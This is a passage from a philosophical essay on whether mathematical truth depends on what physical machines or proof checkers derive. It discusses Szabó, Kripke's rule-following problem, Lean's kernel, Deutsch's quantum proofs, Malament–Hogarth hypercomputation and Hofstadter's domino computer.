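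The account has more trouble when the laptops disagree. Suppose they print the same million theorems and then one prints a formula that the other never does. Szabó can say that they are no longer similar, but similarity is symmetric, so it doesn't tell us which laptop has gone wrong. He could make one device the standard, as scientists did with a metal cylinder near Paris that defined the kilogram until 2019. Over a century, the masses of the cylinder and its copies drifted apart by roughly 50 millionths of a gram, and by definition the copies were wrong. Many scientists suspected that the cylinder had changed, and eventually they replaced it with a definition that doesn't depend on any one object. Mathematicians would be at least as unhappy with a standard laptop, because by definition it could never make a mistake.

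Szabó also says that the rules of a formal system are real physical constraints. In a game of chess on a computer, the state of a disc's surface helps to determine how a knight can move. But a scratch on the disc might let the knight move like a bishop. If the rules are whatever constrains the pieces, the computer would then be playing a different game correctly. Frege wrote in 1903 that only a player, not a piece, can obey or disobey the rules of chess. Computers now move the pieces without a player, but to call the disc faulty we still need Frege's distinction between what happens on the board and what the rules allow.

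Another difficulty arises if forming a theory is part of what makes a device implement a formal system. Two identical laptops that nobody has ever thought about would not run the same system, even though they would print the same formulas. What each laptop prints would still be an objective physical fact, as Szabó wants. But "PA derives A" is supposed to be about PA, and which laptops count as PA would depend partly on us.

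### Ramos-Díaz's argument against physicalism

Ramos-Díaz thinks that Kripke's problem refutes physicalism altogether. He assumes that any problem about rocks and walls has a solution, and argues as follows:

1. Suppose that physical devices follow mathematical rules.
2. If physicalism is true, they do so solely because of their physical properties.
3. Nothing can follow two incompatible rules at the same time and in the same respect.
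4. Physical properties alone never exclude every rule that is incompatible with a given one, as the wire and its ten pulses show.

Ramos-Díaz concludes that if physical properties alone determined which rule a device follows, it would follow incompatible rules, which is impossible. So a device can follow a definite rule only if something else, such as its designer's intentions, helps determine the rule. But people evidently follow definite rules when they do mathematics, so he infers that they have abilities that no purely physical thing could have.

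The argument seems to depend on two senses of "follow". In a weak sense, a device follows a rule if its outputs agree with the rule in every case it can handle. The wire follows both identity and quidentity in this sense, without contradiction, because the two functions agree up to ten. In a stronger sense, a device follows a rule only if departures from the rule count as mistakes. The wire's physical properties plausibly don't determine which rule it follows in this stronger sense. If so, we should conclude that the wire by itself follows neither rule, not that it follows both.

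A physicalist can accept this conclusion about the wire and say that designers and users determine what counts as a mistake. If the designers are physical too, the facts that determine this are still physical, though they are spread over a whole community and its history. Ramos-Díaz replies that physical designers would be just as indeterminate as the wire, so they would need interpreters too, and so on. He thinks the regress has to end with a mind that is not purely physical.

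But it isn't clear how a non-physical mind would end it. In his 1982 book on Wittgenstein, Kripke considered whether a special mental state could make it true that a person means addition and not quaddition, and his sceptic found this no more convincing than an appeal to behaviour. A mind that has done only finitely many sums also needs something to settle the correct answers to the others. Ramos-Díaz says that each act of adding already contains all the other cases, since adding just is the operation that would give the correct answer to them. This describes what needs explaining, and calling the mind non-physical doesn't explain it.

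Ramos-Díaz mentions Szabó's work and says that attempts to reduce mathematical structures to physical ones fail for the same reason. Szabó could reply that his formal systems don't follow infinite rules at all. They are physical objects, probably finite, and "Σ ⊢ A" only describes what happens in them. This avoids the argument, but then Stabler's wire has no correct output when eleven pulses go in.

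A defender of the derivability thesis who uses abstract machines doesn't have these problems, because we identify an abstract machine by its table. The defender still has to explain how we can learn about the machine from a device, but this question concerns how we know which sentences are derivable, not what makes them derivable.

### What a proof checker shows

This question has become practical now that people accept proofs because a computer has checked them. When mathematicians accept a long proof in Lean, they rely on several things the proof doesn't establish. The formal statement has to express the theorem they care about. Lean's rules have to be consistent, and the program that checks the proof has to apply them correctly. The compiler that translated the program and the processor that runs it also have to work.

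Lean's design reduces the amount of software that people have to trust. Programs called tactics, which can be long and unreliable, help construct a proof, but a smaller program called the kernel checks the result. In *Metamathematics in lean 4* (Carneiro and Mac, 2021), an online discussion between two Lean users, Mario Carneiro explained that most of Lean 4 was written in Lean but that the kernel was not yet. Even if someone wrote a kernel in Lean and proved in Lean that it was correct, we would need another program to check that proof, and some other reason to trust the first such program.

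Even the simplest rule relies on a match between physical things and symbols. Modus ponens derives Q from P and (P → Q), but only if P is the same formula in both premises. In a computer, the two Ps are charges in different memory cells. In the discussion, Carneiro, who calls himself a formalist, said that in a strict philosophical sense he wouldn't say that "a" is identical to "a", because the two letters are in different places. His opponent, Mac, answered that this is why we need the abstract notion of a character before we can do formal logic. The kernel treats two strings as the same if they match symbol by symbol, and its designers decided which physical differences to ignore.

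We can guard against some errors by using a second checker, preferably one written by different people in a different programming language and run on different hardware. If each checker wrongly accepts one faulty proof in a thousand and their errors are unrelated, both will accept only one faulty proof in a million. In practice some errors will be related, since the programmers may have misunderstood the same sentence in the description of Lean's rules. If the rules allowed a derivation of 0 = 1, every checker should accept it, so agreement among any number of checkers can't show that the rules are consistent. It also can't show that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem.

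Agreement between checkers doesn't solve Kripke's problem either. Two checkers that have agreed on every proof so far may both fit a strange set of rules that differs from Lean's only for proofs too long for either to handle. But this doesn't matter for checking a particular proof. The 616,000 lines about the Navier–Stokes equations contain finitely many steps, and the checkers only need to have treated those steps correctly. Kripke's problem matters much more for a claim about everything a system can derive, because no device has run through all the cases.

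If two checkers disagree about a proof, their programmers can look for the first step that one accepts and the other rejects, and compare it with the written rules, so they don't have to treat either checker as the standard. Usually one of the programs has a bug, and its own programmer will agree that it needs fixing. Sometimes the written rules are ambiguous, and people have to decide what they want the rules to be.

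## What explains the machine's existence and behaviour

Programmers can settle a disagreement between two proof checkers by consulting the written rules. But the rules don't guarantee that any checkers will exist or that a checker will follow them. Opponents of the derivability thesis can therefore also argue that it makes mathematical truth depend on machines that might never have existed, and that it doesn't explain why the machines exist or behave as they do.

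### If there had been no machines

The argument from contingency goes as follows, with "machine" covering brains and people with pen and paper:

1. A mathematical sentence is true exactly if some machine derives it.
2. There might never have been any machines. The universe might have contained nothing but thin gas.
3. In that case, nothing would have derived 2 + 3 = 5.
4. So 2 + 3 = 5 would not have been true.
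5. But 2 + 3 = 5 would have been true even then.

Since 4 and 5 contradict each other, and 2 and 3 are hard to deny, the argument concludes that 1 is false. As it stands, it works only against the actual-device reading. A defender who means abstract Turing machines can reject 2, but must then believe in abstract objects. A defender who means possible devices can say that the laws of nature would still have allowed a device to derive 2 + 3 = 5. To answer this, a critic has to consider what would be true under different laws.

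Eliezer Yudkowsky defends a position close to 5 in an imagined conversation. His opponent holds that "2 + 3 = 5" means only that people who picture two dots and three dots end up picturing five. Yudkowsky replies that if a burst of neutrinos hit his brain and made him picture six, he would say that 2 + 3 = 6, but he would be wrong. The change to his brain would not change arithmetic, just as tampering with a calculator would not.

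The opponent answers that Yudkowsky is using his present, undamaged brain to work out what 2 + 3 would be in the imagined case, so he naturally gets the usual answer. The opponent concludes that a brain produces the impression that the sum doesn't depend on any brain.

Yudkowsky replies that this is true of all beliefs. His beliefs about gravity come from his brain too, but if neutrinos changed them, he still couldn't fly. A psychiatrist paid by the defence will call any defendant insane, while the opinion of one paid by the judge depends on the defendant. Similarly, an undamaged brain gives evidence about the sum. He also distinguishes the question "What is 2 + 3?" from "What will I answer if someone asks me for 2 + 3?" A calculator that answered the second question would be right whatever number it displayed.

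This is a good reply to anyone who identifies truth with the output of a single brain. It doesn't establish 5, because a defender of the thesis can say that the damaged brain is wrong by the standard of all the other brains and calculators. The universe of thin gas has no brains or calculators to set that standard, but the defender can still say that we are describing that universe from ours, and that "true" means "derivable by the machines there actually are". Then 2 + 3 = 5 is true of the gas universe too, though it is strange that a laptop here should make it true there.

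As evidence that 2 + 3 = 5 holds outside brains, Yudkowsky points out that two sheep and three sheep make five sheep, that the same is true of rocks, and that calculators correctly predict both. Some of what seems obvious about 5 may come from facts like these. A defender of the thesis can agree that two molecules and three others would be five molecules even if nobody had a calculator. But in a universe with finitely many molecules, no collection of them corresponds to "There are infinitely many primes". When his opponent asks where the fact that 2 + 3 = 5 is, if not in the brain, Yudkowsky admits he doesn't know.

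### As contingent as plastic

Szabó accepts that mathematics is as contingent as the laws of nature, and he quotes a phrase he credits to Paracelsus, that God can make "a triangle with four sides" as well as "an ass with three tails". Mathematical facts are still "eternal and independent from us", because the laws of nature determine which formal systems can exist, just as they determined the properties of PVC before anyone had made it.

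Some philosophers, including Hartry Field, have argued that numbers might or might not have existed. Szabó's claim is different, because he thinks that there are no numbers and that it is contingent whether Σ ⊢ A.

His answer deals well with the past, when the laws were the same, but it is hard to say how different laws could have changed what follows from some axioms. This is easy to say for PVC, because if the electric force were weaker, the atoms in the molecule would hold together less tightly and the plastic would soften at a different temperature.

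For derivations, we can use the account in *Intrinsic, extrinsic, and the constitutive a priori* (Szabó 2019) of the nine lines that derive p(e, p(e, e)) = e. Line 1 is an instance of axiom G2 because the black and white pixels in the two places have the same arrangement. Line 2 follows from line 1 by generalization because copying line 1 into the pattern for that rule produces the arrangement in line 2. The other lines work similarly.

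Under different physical laws, the pixels might fade before anyone could display all nine lines, and there would be no derivation. Or a computer might respond to lines 2 and 3 by printing something other than line 4, in which case it would not have applied modus ponens. So the laws determine whether anyone can produce the list, but any list with these shapes is a derivation, whatever the laws are. The material doesn't matter either, since chalk, ink and pixels can all display the same nine lines. Softening does depend on the material, so a wooden model of a PVC molecule doesn't soften when PVC does.

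Szabó could reply that chalk, ink and pixels obey the actual laws, under which marks keep their shapes, and that under laws that allowed no stable marks, there would be no formal systems and no facts about what they derive. This reply is consistent, but it fits badly with how physicists reason about other laws. They can calculate that if gravity weakened with the cube of the distance instead of the square, a slight disturbance could send a planet in a circular orbit spiralling into its star. They use ordinary calculus for this, without first asking whether its theorems would hold under such a law. Szabó can say that they are using a formal system in our universe to describe another. But if our mathematics reliably describes universes with other laws, it is hard to see what God could change to make a triangle with four sides.

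### What physics lets people prove

Another view connecting mathematics with physics is that the laws of nature determine what people can prove but not what is true. Deutsch, Ekert and Lupacchini (1999) defend it in *Machines, Logic and Quantum Physics* with examples from quantum computing.

One example uses a half-silvered mirror, which reflects a photon half the time and lets it through the other half. The photon has two possible paths, labelled 0 and 1. After one mirror, it is equally likely to be on either path, whichever it started on. After two such mirrors in a row, it always comes out on the path it didn't start on, although we might expect it to be equally likely to be on either. The two mirrors together therefore compute "not".

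Quantum theory explains this by giving each change an amplitude, a number whose squared size is a probability. The amplitude for staying on the same path is i/√2, where i is the square root of −1, and the amplitude for switching is 1/√2. A photon could start and end on path 0 either by staying at both mirrors, with amplitude (i/√2)² = −1/2, or by switching at both, with amplitude (1/√2)² = 1/2. These amplitudes add up to 0, so a photon that starts on path 0 never ends there. Each mirror in effect performs half of a "not". Logicians had no reason to recognise this half-operation until physicists found a device that performs it.

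Deutsch and colleagues conclude that the usual definition of proof is too narrow. An ordinary computer can record its steps as a derivation that someone can check. A quantum computer may follow so many paths at once that a list of the steps would fill the observable universe many times over. They therefore want to call the process itself a proof, even when no list exists.

This would change what counts as a derivation but wouldn't add any theorems that an abstract machine can't derive. Deutsch (2018) notes in *The Mathematicians' Misconception* that quantum computers and Turing machines compute the same functions of whole numbers and differ only in speed. He adds that we know this only from quantum theory, which may not be the final theory of physics.

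The misconception in Deutsch's title is that proof has a correct definition independent of physics. He thinks Turing avoided it, because he takes Turing's phrase "would naturally be regarded as computable" to mean computable in nature. This reading is strained, since Turing argued from what a person with paper can see and remember, and "naturally" most likely means "reasonably". When Deutsch gave a talk on the subject in Oxford, Robin Gandy, who had worked with Turing, said he had never heard "such a load of rubbish", though he later conceded that there might be a grain of truth in it.

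Deutsch also separates proof from truth, which matters more for the derivability thesis. He says that Fermat's last theorem is not a physical fact, although any proof of it is a physical process. *David Deutsch's claim about "mathematicians' misconception"* (Gordeew, 2020) reproduces an email in which Timothy Chow quotes Deutsch as writing that different laws of physics would make different assertions provable, but that this "would make no difference to which mathematical assertions are *true*". Chow thinks the misconceptions are Deutsch's own. A defender of the thesis who ties derivability to physical devices has a more basic disagreement with Deutsch, because on that view truth has to change along with what devices can prove.

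### Computers that finish infinite searches

What devices can prove might depend on physics, as general relativity illustrates. In relativity, two clocks that travel by different routes between the same two events can measure different amounts of time. In a Malament–Hogarth spacetime, the difference can be infinite. *The extent of computation in Malament-Hogarth spacetimes* defines it as a spacetime with an event p whose past contains a route of infinite duration. A computer could travel this route forever, by its own clock, and still send a signal to p from any point along the way.

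*Quantum Information Theory and the Foundations of Quantum Mechanics* describes a simple example by John Earman and John Norton. They start with flat spacetime, stretch it around a point r by a factor that grows without limit closer to r, and then remove r. A traveller heading for the missing point can take infinitely long to get there, but an observer elsewhere needs only a finite time to reach an event that has the whole journey in its past.

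In such a spacetime, someone could find out whether the 215-state machine that searches ZF for a contradiction ever halts:

1. A computer sets off on the infinite route. It runs the 215-state machine and sends a signal if the machine halts.
2. An observer travels to p by a short route that takes, say, an hour.
3. If the machine ever halts, the observer receives the signal by the time they reach p. If there has been no signal by then, the machine never halts.

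*Some Thoughts on Hypercomputation* (2009) suggests settling Goldbach's conjecture in the same way, by having the computer check every even number. It also describes Gábor Etesi and István Németi's proposal to use a slowly rotating black hole, with the computer staying outside while the observer falls in.

The method works for every Turing machine, so it would solve the halting problem. Mark Hogarth also described more complicated arrangements that would decide every sentence of arithmetic, but these need more than one infinite search. For example, to decide whether there are infinitely many twin primes, a computer has to check, for every n, whether there is a pair above n. It could start a separate infinite search for each n and use the results in a further infinite search over all n.

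Suppose one universe allows such searches, another allows only ordinary computers, and people in both start from ZF. If ZF is consistent, a device in the first universe can establish N, the sentence that the 215-state machine never halts, but no device in the second can derive it from ZF. If truth is whatever a device can establish from the chosen axioms, N is true in the first universe but not in the second. But the machine has the same table in both, so if it halted in one, the same finite list of steps would make it halt in the other. So N can't be true in only one of them.

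A defender might object that the observer has no derivation of N, because the absence of a signal isn't a list of formulas. If so, truth doesn't vary between the two universes. But the defender is then counting only finite lists of formulas as derivations, regardless of what nature allows, so they can no longer say that the laws of nature determine what is derivable.

Such searches may not exist in our universe. The computer would need unlimited memory and could never break down. Many physicists also suspect that every physically reasonable spacetime is globally hyperbolic, which means roughly that the state of the universe at one time determines the rest. Malament–Hogarth spacetimes are not globally hyperbolic. *A proof of the Geroch-Horowitz-Penrose formulation of the strong cosmic censor conjecture* (2012) finds that, conversely, every spacetime that isn't globally hyperbolic is a Malament–Hogarth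 one in a generalised sense. But it would be very odd if the truth of N depended on an open question about black holes.

### What the theorems leave out

The argument from explanation does not involve other possible universes. It concerns the machines we have:

1. The thesis explains mathematical truth by what a machine derives.
2. A machine derives something only if it exists and keeps to its rules.
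3. No theorem of the system states that the machine exists and keeps to its rules. The theorems of the group system are strings of symbols such as e, i and p. PA can describe what follows from a machine's table, but not whether anything made of silicon behaves in that way.
4. So the thesis relies on facts that it does not explain.

A formalist can accept all this and reply that formalism was only meant to explain mathematical truth. Someone who explains rust as iron reacting with oxygen and water doesn't also have to explain why iron exists. Laptops exist because companies build them, and it is up to physicists to explain why the laws of nature allow them. Deutsch (1985) agrees that the answer lies in physics. In *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, he argues that people can build calculators because the laws of physics happen to permit physical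 models of operations such as addition, and that logic and mathematics don't explain this.

This is a good answer as long as the explanation of the machine's behaviour doesn't depend on mathematical truths. If it does, the thesis is circular, because the machine is supposed to explain those truths.

### Why a domino stays standing

In his 2007 book *I Am a Strange Loop*, Douglas Hofstadter imagines a computer made of dominoes. Each has a spring that stands it up again shortly after it falls, so signals can travel around loops, split and join. The network tests whether a number is prime. To test 641, someone places 641 dominoes in a row in a reserved place and starts the network. Loops of dominoes then test possible divisors, and if one divides 641 evenly, a signal runs down a particular line of dominoes. If an onlooker asks why a domino in that line never falls, we could answer that the domino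 before it never falls, or that 641 is prime.

Hofstadter thinks that "because 641 is prime" is the better explanation. Deutsch agreed in *Going loopy over consciousness*, his review of the book for Physics World, and wrote that he saw "no escape from this argument". He was disappointed that Hofstadter later seemed to abandon it by saying that physical law is enough to determine what material things do. Deutsch pointed out that physical laws don't push anything either, and that they are predictions and explanations, but not the only ones.

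We learn more from knowing that 641 is prime than from knowing that the previous domino stayed up. We can work out that the domino would have fallen for 640 or 642, but not for 643, which is also prime. We can also expect the same result from a network with a completely different layout.

But the explanation is incomplete. In flannel jesus's 2024 forum discussion *Mathematical Truths Causal Relation to What Happens Inside a Computer*, one reader objected that a number's being prime explains the result only because someone arranged the dominoes to test for it. If there were a gap in the line, the domino would stay up for 640 too. So the explanation has to include the layout and how dominoes fall, and these may be enough without mentioning primes. Testing 641 only requires trying the nine primes up to 23 as divisors. For each one, the network in effect divides the row of 641 dominoes into equal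 groups, with some left over. Groups of two leave one, groups of seven leave four, and so on. On this view, "641 is prime" is a short description of what happens in the network.

Whenever we put 641 dominoes or pebbles in groups of seven, four are left over. A platonist can explain this by appealing to a fact about the number 641. A formalist can express the claim without numbers, as with the people in the kitchen and the hall, and say that it follows by logic. The example gives us little reason to prefer the platonist's explanation.

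The explanation "the domino stands because 641 is prime" is more awkward for someone who thinks "641 is prime" is true because a machine derives it. If the machine is the domino network, the explanation is circular, because the network gives the result "prime" by leaving that line of dominoes standing. If the machine is a laptop in another room, what it prints has no effect on the dominoes. A defender of the thesis can explain why the network and the laptop agree, since people designed both to carry out the same test. But then the fact that 641 is prime only summarises what such machines do and does not explain it, so the defender has to give up an explanation that Hofstadter and Deutsch both found compelling.

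### Physics in the language of mathematics

Physicists explain how a transistor works with the equations of quantum mechanics. If the mathematics in these equations is true only because machines derive it, the explanation seems circular, because the machine depends on physics, physics depends on mathematics, and mathematics depends on the machine. Gordeew makes a related objection to Deutsch, that physicists apparently derived their laws from earlier, abstract ideas about inference.

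A transistor doesn't depend on how people arrived at the laws that describe it. Electrons moved through crystals long before anyone wrote an equation about them. Explaining the machine by physics therefore makes the thesis circular only if physical facts consist partly of mathematical facts. Field tried to show that they don't, and he succeeded to a large extent with Newton's theory of gravity. Philosophers still disagree about whether anyone can do the same for quantum mechanics, which we need to explain transistors. A defender of the thesis who explains the machine by physics has to hope that someone can, or find another reason to think that the mathematics only describes what the electrons do.

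Our reasons for trusting computers are also partly circular. Deutsch and colleagues point out that nobody has tested a machine on all the arithmetic it can do, and that anyone able and willing to do so wouldn't need the machine. We trust it partly because we know the physics of its parts. But physicists use computers to work out what their theories predict, and engineers use computers to design chips.

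This circle is fairly harmless because results within it can still disagree. In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely was adding up the reciprocals of twin primes when he found that Intel's new Pentium chip got some divisions wrong. He traced the error to the chip by repeating the calculation on other computers. The Pentium's engineers had relied on computers too, but other computers still exposed the mistake.

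### A chain of devices

Szabó has a similar problem, because on his view describing a physical formal system, L, requires another one, M, and describing M requires a third. This chain is harmless if L has its properties independently of M, since we can then stop describing at any point. We can photograph a camera with a second camera, and the second with a third, but the first has a lens whether or not we photograph it.

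In his 2019 paper, however, Szabó argues that an object can have a property only if the term for that property has a meaning. On his account, the term gets its meaning from a physical theory, so the object can have the property only if other physical objects exist. His example is electric field strength, which physicists define as the force on a unit test charge at rest. They could have described the field with a different quantity, and nothing about the field required this one.

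If this is right, the chain is no longer harmless. L has the property of deriving A only if M exists and its formulas have the right meaning. But having that meaning is also a property, so M has it only if a further device gives meaning to the term for that property. Each device relies on the next, and Szabó doesn't think there are infinitely many devices. He could let some devices rely on each other in a circle, but then it is unclear how any of them gets its properties.

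Szabó would do better to drop this claim. People choose which quantities to define, but the force on a test charge doesn't depend on the choice. His comparison with PVC needs a similar independence. If PVC had properties only once there was a theory of them, the laws of nature could not have determined those properties before anyone thought about plastics. The same goes for facts about derivability, which he wants to be objective and discoverable. But if he drops the claim, what L prints is a fact about L alone, and M only helps people describe it.

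### Whether platonism explains more

Platonists have to explain why a laptop's output matches the facts about numbers, even though numbers can't affect the laptop. They can explain this in two parts. First, engineers built the laptop to follow certain rules, and physics explains why it follows them. Second, the rules lead only from truths to truths, so a laptop that starts from true axioms and follows the rules will print only truths.

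Formalists can accept the physical part of the explanation unchanged, because believing that numbers exist doesn't help explain why a circuit is reliable. Deutsch and colleagues are platonists, but they claim only that our success in learning mathematics is no more miraculous than our success in learning about the physical world.

Platonism also doesn't explain why nature allows the machines it does. Deutsch notes that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a computer designed in the nineteenth century but never built, could have computed any computable function. It could also, apparently, have simulated the motion of any physical object, which he thinks Ada Lovelace was the first to understand. Neither ability follows from the other, so only the laws of physics can explain why one machine has both. The computable functions are a tiny part of those that platonists believe in, and nothing about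 the others explains why machines can compute only these. Deutsch adds that supposing our universe is a program on some alien computer wouldn't help, because we would then have to ask why that computer runs only computable things.

Platonists can better explain why a machine that follows its rules *must* give a certain result. They can say that the result is a fact about the rules, and that this fact holds whatever the machine is made of and whatever the laws of nature are. But they usually just assume that facts about abstract objects are necessary. In a passage that Szabó quotes, Dummett objects that if God created the platonist's realm as well as the physical world, conditions in that realm must be as contingent as those in the physical world. A platonist will probably deny that anyone created numbers, but that doesn't explain why numbers couldn't have been different.

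Yudkowsky suggests that sheep, rocks and calculators must have "something like a common cause", since 2 + 3 comes to 5 with all of them. Szabó's principle that correlations have causal explanations works well for the calculators, because people designed them to match the results of counting. It is less clear that the principle applies to sheep and rocks, because a correlation is a tendency for two things to vary together, and the number of rocks we get by putting two together with three others never varies. If there are two rocks here, three different ones there and no others, it follows that there are five. Neither a causal history nor a realm of numbers seems to add anything to that explanation, although it still relies on one claim following from the other.
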